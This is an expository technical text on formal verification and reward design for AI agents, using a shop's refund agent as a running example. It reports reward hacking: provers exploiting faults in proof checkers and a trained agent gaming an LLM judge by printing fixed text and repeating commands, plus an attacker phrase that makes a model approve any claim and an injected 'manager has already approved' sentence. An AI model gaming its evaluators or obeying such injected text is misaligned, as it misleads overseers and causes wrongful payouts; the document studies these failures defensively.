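Most proofs about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, use a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function *R* and the probabilities *T* of moving from one state to another after each action. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, used Coq to verify two standard methods for finding the best policy. One of them, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value *V* of each state and improves it repeatedly:

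*V*ₙ₊₁(*s*) = maxₐ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · (*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*ₙ(*s*′))

For each action, the formula averages the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, then takes the highest average. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This converges because each update brings any two guesses closer together. If they differ by at most *d* in any state, they differ by at most γ*d* after the update. Both calculations add the same rewards, so the rewards cancel. The discount factor γ shrinks the remaining difference, and neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge it. With γ = 0.9, 50 updates reduce the difference to at most about 0.5% of the original. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the guesses approach a single set of values, and CertRL proves that these are the optimal ones.

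Because the rewards cancel, the proof works for every reward function, including bad ones. Vajjha and colleagues demonstrate the library with a turtle on a grid of 25 squares. The turtle gets 1 point for a star, 2 for reaching the green square and −10 for a red square, and a quarter of its moves go opposite to the direction it chose. They prove in Coq that this game is a Markov decision process, so all their theorems apply to it. If somebody had typed 10 instead of −10, the theorems would still apply, and the optimal policy would send the turtle to the red squares.

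### Learning from experience

Value iteration needs the exact probabilities *T*, which a shop doesn't know. Q-learning instead learns from experience. After each action, it moves its estimate of that action's value a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 for approving a claim rises to 0.55 if the reward is 1 and no further steps follow.

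In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved in Lean that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1, and also proved convergence for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a given policy is. Both results were already well known, but Zhang argues that convergence proofs in this field are prone to mistakes. A peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm needed a correction that withdrew one of its main results, and an established textbook had a major gap in its first edition.

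These are the main assumptions behind the three sets of proofs:

| Proofs | Method | What the user supplies or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Brede and Botta | Backward induction | The reward function, a measure that meets the three conditions, a fixed number of steps and finitely many next states |
| Vajjha and colleagues | Value and policy iteration | The reward function, exact transition probabilities and finitely many states |
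| Zhang | Q-learning | The reward function, finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for gathering experience, and suitable step sizes |

None of these theorems covers the training of a language model. Zhang's proof is for Q-learning with a table that has one entry for each state and action, and no table could list every email that a customer might write. The theorem also requires a fixed policy for gathering experience, but a language model's policy changes as it learns.

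Even a theorem without these restrictions would not help with the ticket score. If the shop reduced its emails to a few categories and met all of Zhang's conditions, the proof would guarantee that Q-learning gives approval the highest value in every category.

### A formal theory of preferences

If the reward function is what these proofs leave open, one might try to derive it from people's preferences. The standard result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem of 1944. It concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes, and a person who ranks them. The ranking must satisfy four axioms:

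- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if *p* is at least as good as *q*, and *q* as *r*, then *p* is at least as good as *r*.
- **Continuity:** if *q* ranks between *p* and *r*, some mixtures of *p* and *r* are better than *q* and others are worse.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change their order.

By the theorem, every such ranking has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can construct this function by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If a manager is indifferent between a late but correct refund and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the late refund has a utility of 0.7.

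Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalizes the theorem in Lean and claims to build certified reward learning on it, with machine-checked proofs that models learned from preference data satisfy the theorem's axioms. The published code doesn't support that claim. It assumes the central statement about reward learning as a Lean axiom instead of proving it. The statement requires the preference data to have "sufficient coverage", which the code defines as containing at least one comparison. Its conclusion covers only completeness and transitivity, not continuity or independence.

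The axiom is also inconsistent with the rest of the code. A reward model in Li's definition contains a utility function and a preference relation. The relation follows from the utility function by default, but a programmer can supply a different one, such as a relation that ranks *p* above *q* and compares nothing else. If the dataset contains only that comparison, all the axiom's conditions hold, so the axiom implies that the relation can compare any two lotteries, which is false. As with LLMExec, Lean would then accept a proof of any statement.

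Li's function for turning preferences into utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. Comments in the code list example results of 0.85 for Apple's shares and 0.72 for Microsoft's, which this function can't produce.

Li also defines what it means for an AI system's preferences to be aligned with people's. In simplified form, two of the conditions are:

```lean
deference : (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
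safety    : catastrophic x → p x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p
```

Here `pref p q` means that the AI ranks *p* at least as high as *q*. The safety condition is supposed to make the AI avoid any lottery *p* that could end in catastrophe. It does this by requiring that some lottery *q* rank at least as high as *p*. But every lottery ranks at least as high as itself, so *q* can be *p*, and the condition rules out nothing.

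The deference condition in the code is backwards. Suppose *p* is refunding everybody, *q* is handling each claim carefully, and people prefer *q* to everything they prefer *p* to. The code then requires the AI to rank refunding everybody at least as high as careful handling. Li's English explanation states the condition correctly, but Lean checks only the code.

A faultless version would not solve the shop's original problem. Any utility function produces a ranking that satisfies the four axioms, including a function that gives 1 to every ticket without a complaint and 0 to the rest. The axioms require consistent preferences, and an agent that refunds everybody can meet that requirement.

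### Proof checkers as a source of reward

Rewards are much harder to misspecify in mathematics. If a theorem's statement is right, any valid proof is what the mathematician wanted, and a proof assistant can check validity automatically. But provers have exploited faults in the checkers that supplied their reward, so *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) recommends a separate audit of accepted proofs.

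A model that gets a reward only for a complete proof learns little from a failed attempt. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) therefore also reward individual tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof. Every tactic in a successful proof gets a score of 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. If the third of five tactics fails, the fourth counts as an error even if Lean reports no error in it, because the model wrote it to continue a broken proof.

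During training, every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt shares the credit for the overall result. The first token of each tactic also gets credit for that tactic. With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one prover's success rate from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. On a second benchmark, ProofNet, the rate was almost unchanged (19.0% compared with 19.1%).

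Lean guarantees that an accepted tactic is logically sound, but not that it contributes anything to the proof. A reward for sound steps is therefore less reliable than a reward for a complete proof, even though both come from the same checker.

### Three levels of reward for open-ended tasks

Most agent tasks have no formal statement of everything the user wants. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) combines ordinary tests with the step contracts of Lean4Agent to train agents that repair software and work in a terminal. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. Another model translates the plan into Lean as a series of stages with preconditions and postconditions, and assigns each of the agent's later steps to a stage.

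Each step then gets three scores. The outcome α is 1 if the finished work passes the tests and −1 if it doesn't. The stage score β is 1 if the stage achieved its postcondition and −1 if it didn't. The tool-call score γ is −1 if the step broke one of a list of rules and 0 otherwise. The reward *r* combines them as follows:

```
r0 = α + 0.5·β     if α = 1
r0 = α + 0.2·β     if α = −1

r1 = r0            if γ = 0
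r1 = min(−1, r0)   if γ = −1

r  = r1            if 0% or at least 75% of attempts pass
r  = α             otherwise
```

Training compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, or all pass, the outcome alone gives training nothing to compare, so the stage and tool-call scores matter most there. When they count, the possible rewards are:

| Tests | Stage goal | Reward | Reward if the step broke a rule |
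|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Achieved | 1.5 | −1 |
| Passed | Missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | Achieved | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failed | Missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A step that breaks no rule always earns more in a successful attempt than in a failed one. This limits the damage from a wrong stage score, but it also prevents the stage scores from correcting a bad outcome test. Suppose the shop counts a ticket as passed if the customer doesn't complain, and a dishonest customer complains whenever the agent declines a claim. Declining then earns at most −0.8, even if the stage score rates it as the right decision, while refunding earns at least 0.5.

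With this method, a model with 9 billion parameters improved from 44.0% to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and one with 27 billion improved from 83.0% to 84.2%. The larger model also improved from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks. These gains include the effect of training on outcomes, but a shorter experiment with the smaller model compared outcome rewards alone with all three levels. With outcome rewards alone, the model improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to about its original level by step 20. With all three levels, it improved steadily for the full 30 steps.

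### A judge that the agent learned to game

As in Lean4Agent, a language model judges the postconditions that code can't check, such as whether a change addresses the cause of a bug. Wang and colleagues worried that an agent might satisfy this judge by going through the required steps without doing the work they call for. If a stage called for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, for example, the agent could run the same test several times without trying to fix the program.

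That is why the tool-call score exists. Its rules penalize the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands and scripts that only print fixed text, steps without an action, and repeating a command in the same stage when nothing has changed. The score can only lower a reward, so an agent can't use it to increase its reward.

When Wang and colleagues removed these penalties, the agent soon learned to game the judge by printing text and repeating commands that achieved nothing. Repeated commands rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, and the success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 49.4% instead of 56.0%. With the penalties, this behaviour almost disappeared, but the rules detect only the tricks on the list, so the agent may have found others.

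Wang and colleagues also measured how often the models that produce the scores make mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 1,200 attempts from the training data:

| Task | Items reviewed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the conditions for each stage | 32,295 | 8.03% |
| Assigning steps to stages | 20,235 | 6.21% |
| Deciding whether a stage achieved its goal | 5,912 | 4.84% |

The researchers checked 180 of these reviews by hand and disagreed with one. Wrong decisions about stages usually happened because the judge was given only part of a long record. Training was stable despite these errors, but even a low average error rate can still be a problem because training reinforces whatever behaviour the judge wrongly approves.

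Lean only combines the individual judgements according to the formula for each stage. If the judge wrongly decides that a change fixes a bug, Lean will apply the formula correctly to that wrong judgement and output that the stage achieved its goal.

A judgement that the agent met its goal can be correct even if the goal omits a requirement. In one task, the agent had to write a list of text replacements that turns any chess position into all the positions White can legally reach in one move. After 80 training steps, it achieved its goals in five of six stages, including the final verification, but failed two of the four tests. Its program allowed the king to castle out of check, which is illegal. The agent's own plan had required only that the path be clear and that the player still have the right to castle. The tests caught the mistake by comparing the program's moves with those of an established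 chess library, but the shop has no comparable reference for the refunds its customers deserve.

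## What can be guaranteed about the model's own output?

A customer, Ana, emails the shop to report that order 1042 never arrived. The refund agent's model reads the email and replies with text, which the scaffolding must turn into a typed value before other code can use it. Suppose the model swaps two digits:

```json
{ "decision": "Approve", "orderId": 1024, "amountCents": 4000 }
```

Order 1024 exists and cost $40, but Ben placed it. Several checks can run on this reply before it reaches the payment service, but most of them would not detect the mistake.

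### Forcing the form of a reply

A model writes one token at a time, giving each possible token a probability before the decoder picks a token. Constrained decoding first removes every token that can't lead to a valid reply. After `"orderId":`, for instance, it might allow only the start of a whole number. The developer describes valid replies in a JSON schema, which lists the fields and their types. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes this method for Claude's replies, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes it for the arguments of tool calls.

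Despite this guarantee, a reply may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or runs out of tokens. Claude may also change the capitalization of a listed value, for example by writing "Ask Human" where the schema has "Ask human", so the scaffolding should ignore case when it compares values. Anthropic also doesn't support a minimum or maximum for numbers, so a schema can't keep `amountCents` below the price of the order, or even above zero.

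However, a schema can list the permitted values of a field. The scaffolding can identify the email's sender, so it could look up Ana's orders and allow only those numbers in `orderId`. The decoder would then block the 2 in 1024. But if Ana was writing about an order that Ben had placed for her, the decoder would force the model to name one of Ana's own orders, so the schema also needs a "none of these" option.

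### What masking does to the probabilities

Suppose the model is about to fill in the decision. It gives "Approve" a probability of 0.5, "Decline" 0.2 and "Ask human" 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 goes to words that would start an explanation. The decoder removes those words and divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, generalize this to a reply *Y* of *T* tokens. If *Z*ₜ is the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step *t*, then for any permitted reply:

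P_constrained(*Y*) = P(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ · *Z*₂ · … · *Z*_T)

No *Z*ₜ is greater than 1, so a correct reply becomes at least as likely as before, assuming that the constraint permits it and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. But the same is true of permitted replies that are wrong. If "Decline" was the right decision, masking raised its probability from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raised that of "Approve" from 0.5 to 0.625. The scaffolding can't detect a wrong decision in the right format, though it would have detected an explanation where it expected a decision.

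Several earlier studies found that constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models on mathematics and letter puzzles, and attributed most of that loss to differences in the prompts and output formats. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding did at least as well as ordinary decoding, and the most reliable gains came from masking invalid answers. Models can still reason less well inside a JSON field than in free text. Anthropic avoids this by applying the grammar only to the final output, not to the model's thinking.

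### Valid replies with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested how well 21 models extract data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, followed the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but 79.8% of its values were correct, and it got every value right in 46.9% of replies. These percentages may understate what current agents can do, because the scoring is strict (it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American") and the researchers turned off reasoning where they could. The results still show that models follow a schema much more reliably than they fill it in correctly.

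Constrained decoding can hide such errors. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, and constraints raised the share of valid replies to 100% for every model. On a task that required a web search and an email, one model produced a valid email call whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and another left out the email call. The schema allowed the omission because it required only one call. Anthropic's schemas couldn't have prevented it, since they can require a list to have at least one item, but not two or more.

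### Parsing into a checked type

The scaffolding can do the checks that a schema can't. Like `OwnOrder`, `Refund` has a hidden constructor, and only `checkReply` can make one:

```haskell
module Refund (Refund, checkReply) where

data Refund = MakeRefund OwnOrder Cents

checkReply :: Reply -> Shop (Either Problem Refund)
```

`Reply` is the record that matches the schema, and `Either` means that the result is a problem or a refund. The table follows two wrong replies through these checks. In the second, the model chose order 1077, which Ana did place but which arrived safely:

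| Check | Order 1024 (Ben's) | Order 1077 (Ana's, delivered) |
|---|---|---|
| The reply matches the schema | Passes | Passes |
| The order exists | Passes | Passes |
| The amount is above zero and no more than the order cost | Passes | Passes |
| The order belongs to the sender | Fails | Passes |
| The email is about this order | | No general check |

With only the first three checks, the shop would refund Ben for Ana's missing parcel. The ownership check prevents that, but it still allows the payment on order 1077. Code could look for the order number in the email, but a customer may write only "the blue kettle", and then only the model's reading connects the complaint to an order.

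Developers sometimes skip the checks by accident. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* includes a TypeScript example that parses the reply and then casts it to the program's type. The compiler accepts a cast without examining the data, so the documentation warns that the type and the schema must stay in sync. If somebody renames `amountCents` in the schema but not in the type, the program still compiles, but the amount is missing when it runs. Both companies' libraries can generate the schema from the program's type, so the developer maintains only one definition.

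### Contracts and blame

When a check fails, the developer needs to know which side is at fault. Research on gradual typing, which lets typed and untyped code work together in one program, addresses this with contracts that check the values crossing the boundary between the two. Nobody can test a function on all its inputs, so the contract wraps the function and checks each call. If a tool has type `OrderId -> Order`, the caller is at fault for a bad argument and the tool is at fault for a bad result.

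The roles swap when an argument is itself a function. Suppose the model writes a filter of type `Order -> Bool` and passes it to a search tool. The tool now calls the model's code. If the tool passes the filter something other than an order, the contract blames the tool, and if the filter returns "maybe" instead of a Boolean, the contract blames the model's code.

In *Well-Typed Programs Can't Be Blamed* (2009), Philip Wadler and Robert Findler proved that when a check fails between a more precisely typed part of a program and a less precisely typed one, the less precise part is always to blame. The proof separates failures that blame the value inside a check from failures that blame the surrounding code. For each kind, it identifies the pairs of types that can't cause such a failure and shows that this remains true as the program runs.

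In the TypeScript library Effect, a failed tool call can record whether the arguments, the tool's own code or its result caused the failure, according to Effect's *Tool*. If the arguments were wrong, the scaffolding can send the error to the model and ask for another attempt. If the result was wrong, the tool has already run, so another attempt could, for example, refund a customer twice.

Blame depends on what the developer wrote in the contract. If a developer sets a limit of 40 where it should be 4,000 cents, the contract check will assign blame to the model for a correct refund of 2,500 cents. The check assigns no blame for the refund on order 1077, because that reply violated no contract.

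### Tools that appear at run time

Some agents discover tools while they run, for instance by querying a server that uses the Model Context Protocol. The compiler has no types for these tools because they appear after compilation. If the developer supplies an Effect schema for a tool's parameters, the Effect library validates the arguments and gives them types. If the only description is a raw JSON schema from the server, the library passes that schema to the model but doesn't validate the arguments, and the code that handles the call receives a value of type `unknown`.

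In TypeScript, a program can do almost nothing with an `unknown` value until it has checked what the value is. The compiler therefore rejects most code that uses the arguments without checking them, but the developer can still bypass this error with a cast.

### Type-checking code as the model writes it

TACIT and ELBA type-check a program after the model has finished it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the type rules to each token as the model generates it. In the paper's tests of six open models writing TypeScript, 94% of compile errors were type errors, so constraining only the grammar would have prevented few of them.

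An ordinary type checker can't check an incomplete program, so Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that reads the code so far, tracks the variables and their types, and rejects a token if no continuation could be well typed. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. A comma here would cause a type error. The automaton searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to continue with that.

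Mündler and colleagues' method removed 75% of compile errors on one set of problems and 52% on another. The number of programs that passed all their tests rose by 3.5% when models wrote code from a description, 5.0% when they translated it from Python, and 37.0% when they repaired programs that didn't compile. But their checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it only when a model's unconstrained attempt failed to compile.

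Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same method with the constraint always on and got the opposite result. These are the shares of programs that passed all tests on the TypeScript version of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

| Experiment | Model | Unconstrained | Type-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues (only after a failure) | Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% |
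| Mündler and colleagues (only after a failure) | Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Biagiola and colleagues (always on) | Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Biagiola and colleagues (always on) | Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% |

The checker's gaps explain much of the difference. It rejects calls to functions defined later in the file, which TypeScript allows. In one problem, a model usually called `isPalindrome` and defined it further down. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. Of 4,231 unconstrained programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the constraint permits the correct answer.

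When Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format, they could write a checker that accepted every valid file. Constrained decoding then improved correctness by amounts ranging from 2.5% for a large model to 54% for a small one. For the refund agent's short programs, running the real compiler on the finished code seems better because the compiler accepts everything the language allows and few snippets need a retry.

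Other researchers have tried to enforce more than types. *ChopChop* (2025) lets developers program their own constraints, such as requiring new code to be equivalent to a reference program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) aims to produce scripts that always finish and run without errors. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic solver to prevent C programs from dividing by zero, following null pointers or reading uninitialized variables. For example, the model may write `16 / num` only if the earlier code ensures that `num` cannot be zero. Between 22% and 25% of the solver's queries reached the five-second limit, often in the middle of an expression. The system then accepted the token provisionally and relied on a later query to check the whole program so far. If that query failed, the system could not go back and repair the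 code.

### Giving the network a type

All these methods check what comes out of the model. For a smaller network, it is sometimes possible to prove something about the network itself. Suppose the shop also has an image classifier, `damage`, which labels a customer's photo of a parcel "damaged" or "intact". A common requirement is robustness, which means that tiny changes to a photo *x* don't change its label. As a refinement type, it looks like this:

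```
damage : { x' | every pixel of x' is within ε of x }
       → { y  | y has the same label as damage(x) }
```

A toy network with two inputs illustrates the verifier's task. It computes the score 2 · max(0, *x*₁) − *x*₂, and a positive score means "damaged". The photo (0.6, 0.3) scores 0.9. If ε is 0.1, the lowest score among nearby photos is 0.6, at (0.5, 0.4), so they all get the same label and the network has the type. If ε is 0.4, the network doesn't have the type, because the photo (0.2, 0.7) is a counterexample with a score of −0.3.

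Real networks are harder to verify because they contain many units like max(0, *x*₁), each of which can be on or off. With *n* units there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They verified networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 units and five inputs. Later verifiers can rule out many combinations at once. The annual competition for verifiers has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though only for very small changes to the image. Verifiers mostly check robustness and limits on the output for a given range of inputs. Large language models have many more parameters than these networks.

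### From Vehicle to a proof assistant

A network verifier knows nothing about the program around the network, and a proof assistant can't easily reason about millions of weights. Vehicle is a language that connects the two. In slightly simplified syntax, the robustness requirement becomes:

```
@network
damage : Tensor Real [784] -> Tensor Real [2]

@property
robust = forall x . near x => damage x ! 0 <= damage x ! 1
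```

The network takes 784 pixels and returns two scores, the first for "intact" and the second for "damaged". `near x` means that every pixel is within ε of the original photo. In *Vehicle* (2022), the compiler translates the property into queries for the verifier Marabou. If the property holds, the compiler generates code for the proof assistant Agda, where the network appears as a function with a type and a proven property. A programmer can use this function in proofs about the rest of the agent but can't inspect its internals. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the export to other proof assistants. Developers can also use the specification to train the network.

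*Vehicle* (2024) addresses what it calls the embedding gap, the difference between the quantities in a program and the numbers a network receives. A shop's fraud detector might take an order's value and age, both rescaled to between 0 and 1, but the shop wants to state its requirement in dollars and days, for example that an order under $5 from a customer with no earlier refunds never gets the highest risk score. The paper also notes that the proof assistant must accept Vehicle's report that the network meets its specification without checking the verifier's work.

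### Why text is different

Requirements like the one about $5 orders make sense because nearby numbers have similar meanings. This isn't true of text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a verifier could in principle prove that small changes to these numbers don't affect the decision. But most lists of numbers near the one for "never" don't correspond to any word, so the proof would mostly cover inputs that no customer can send.

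A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because a region wide enough to include every way of reporting a missing parcel would probably also include reports of successful deliveries. "The parcel never arrived" and "The parcel finally arrived" differ by one word, but the agent should treat them differently. "Nothing has turned up yet" is the same complaint as the first sentence but shares no words with it.

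One alternative is to list the permitted substitutions and check every combination. If ten words in an email each have five options, counting the original, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. Checking them all may be feasible for a small classifier, but somebody still has to decide which words mean the same, because "same meaning" has no formal definition that a proof could use.

### What a measured error rate adds

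The shop can measure how often the language model's decisions are wrong. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen emails, its true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass this test only 4.9% of the time. A measured bound like this can replace the LLMExec assumption of Wang and colleagues.

Typed code can also act on the model's uncertainty, using a method called conformal prediction. The shop takes 999 emails with known right decisions and scores how badly each right decision fits its email, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave it. The 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new email, the scaffolding keeps every decision whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new email comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places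 in the ranking, so the kept set contains that decision at least 90% of the time. The scaffolding can then pay or decline only when exactly one decision remains, and otherwise ask a person. The 90% is an average over all emails, so the rate may be lower among the emails the agent handles without a person.

Small error rates add up in a long workflow. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole workflow succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the errors are not independent, the probability can range from 80% (when no two errors occur in the same run) to 99% (when they always occur together). For 99% overall with independent errors, each step has to succeed 99.95% of the time, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 error-free tests of each step.

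If checks in typed code catch nine out of ten errors, the rate of undetected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and 98% of runs have none. But the checks have to catch the kinds of mistake the model makes. A schema, for example, would not catch the model choosing the wrong order.

All these rates hold only if future emails resemble the test emails. Suppose the model is wrong on 0.5% of claims about late parcels and 5% of claims about damage. If 90% of the test emails concern late parcels and the rest concern damage, the measured error rate is 0.95%. If a courier then starts damaging more parcels and half the emails concern damage, the same model's error rate rises to 2.75%.

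An attacker can raise the error rate much further. If a certain phrase makes the model approve any claim, and one honest customer in 10,000 happens to use it, the phrase will hardly affect the measured error rate. A dishonest customer who discovers it can put it in every email, and the model will be wrong every time.

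## Which safety properties cannot be written as types?

In a language like Lean, the shop can write almost everything it wants from the refund agent as a type, including that the agent never leaks a fraud note and that every claim eventually gets a decision. Finding the right definition, or proving that the agent satisfies it, is often much harder. Computer scientists sort properties by whether a violation can show up in one moment of one run, only over an endless run, or only when somebody compares several runs, and these differences make some proofs harder than others.

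### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, the last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If a run σ violates the property *P*, there is a point after which nothing can repair it. With σᵢ for the first *i* states of the run:

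σ ∉ *P* ⇒ for some *i*, every continuation β gives σᵢβ ∉ *P*

"Never pay on an order without confirming its owner" is a safety property, because nothing the agent does afterward can undo a violation. The term is technical and has no special connection with harm, so "Always reply in French" is a safety property too.

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, if *P* is the set of runs that satisfy the property, every finite run α has a continuation β such that αβ ∈ *P*. "Every claim eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property. The agent could always decide tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a violation. If the shop adds a deadline of ten days, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a record showing a claim still undecided after ten days proves a violation.

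Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays, but only after a manager approves" combines "no payment before approval" with "a payment eventually happens". To split a property *P*, let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let *L* contain every run that is in *P* or outside *S*. The runs that *S* and *L* share are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite run can be extended to a run in *L*. If a finite run can be extended to a run in *P*, that run is also in *L*. If it can't, it has already violated *S*, so all its continuations are in *L*.

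The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. To prove safety, a programmer finds an invariant, such as a refund budget that never falls below zero. To prove liveness, the programmer finds a quantity that falls as the program proceeds and can't fall forever, such as the number of attempts left in the Lean function `retry`. This proves that the loop finishes, but `retry` can finish with `none`, leaving the customer without a decision.

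### What a run-time monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterizes the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a single run and stopping the program before it breaks a rule. All of them are safety properties. Schneider describes such a monitor as an automaton, which needs two states to enforce "never reply to a customer after reading a fraud note". In the first state, the agent may do anything. Reading a fraud note moves the monitor to the second state, where it stops the program if the agent tries to reply.

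Stopping the program doesn't enforce every safety property. If the monitor halts the agent on day ten, the claim still has no decision.

A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more properties than one that can only stop the program. Suppose the agent's program sends an email confirming a refund and then makes the payment. A monitor that can only stop the program must allow or refuse the email before the payment has succeeded or failed. A monitor that can hold the email back can release it once the payment succeeds, or discard it if the payment fails.

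The monitor must also be able to detect the bad event. "Never refund a parcel that arrived" is a safety property, because the violation occurs when the refund is paid. But the monitor can check only the customer's email and the courier's records, and both may be wrong.

### Properties of many runs

Some requirements, such as noninterference, concern how runs relate to each other. Showing that the fraud note has leaked takes two runs, because no single reply shows it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all its runs.

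A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, but a limit on the average within each run is an ordinary property. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) also counts requirements about knowledge and about robustness as hyperproperties, such as the robustness requirement on the shop's image classifier.

The refund agent's requirements fall into these classes:

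| Requirement | Class | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before the ownership check | Safety | One run, up to the payment |
| At most $100 in refunds per run | Safety | One run, up to the excess payment |
| A decision within ten days | Safety | One run, up to the end of day ten |
| A decision eventually | Liveness | An entire infinite run |
| The fraud note doesn't affect the reply | Hyperproperty | Two or more runs |
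| At most 1% of decisions are wrong | Hyperproperty | The error rate over all runs |

A monitor that observes only one run can't enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter safety property. The two-state automaton does this by blocking every reply, even a harmless one, after the agent reads a note. A type checker can often be more precise because it also examines the branches that a run doesn't take.

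Refining a design can also break a hyperproperty, as Clarkson and Schneider show. Developers often start with a loose specification and then remove some of the choices it allows. This can't break an ordinary property, because every remaining run was already permitted. In their example of a broken hyperproperty, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A narrower version always outputs the secret bit. Similarly, the shop might let the agent word a refusal in either of two ways. An agent that uses the first wording for suspected customers and the second for everyone else follows that rule in every run, but it reveals the fraud note. Retraining the model could produce this pattern without anybody changing the code.

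### Writing the requirements in Lean

Dependent types can express all of these classes. Here are a liveness property and a simple form of noninterference:

```lean
def EventuallyDecided (run : Nat → State) : Prop :=
  ∀ i, claimOpen (run i) → ∃ j, i < j ∧ decided (run j)

def NoLeak (reply : Email → Note → Text) : Prop :=
  ∀ email note₁ note₂, reply email note₁ = reply email note₂

def SafeReplier := { reply : Email → Note → Text // NoLeak reply }
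```

The last line defines the type of reply functions that come with a proof that they don't leak the note.

Lean's logic can express nearly all of mathematics, including probability, so the shop could state a limit on the error rate in the same way. The exceptions are exotic, such as a definition of truth that covers every statement in Lean itself. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that Lean can also state conjectures that nobody has proved. Haskell and Scala have more limited types, but their compilers can check those types without a proof from the programmer.

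### Four obstacles that remain

Some properties are undecidable in general. If the model writes a new program for each email, the shop may want a guarantee that every program will finish on any input. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide this for all programs. The shop can still get its guarantee by making the model use a language in which every program finishes, such as λ-Tool, or by requiring a proof with each program that it finishes, but this excludes some harmless programs.

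Other properties are easy to state but out of reach for a learned component. Suppose the shop wants to be sure that adding the sentence "A manager has already approved this" to an email never changes the model's decision. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the requirement is:

∀ *email*, decide(*email* + *sentence*) = decide(*email*)

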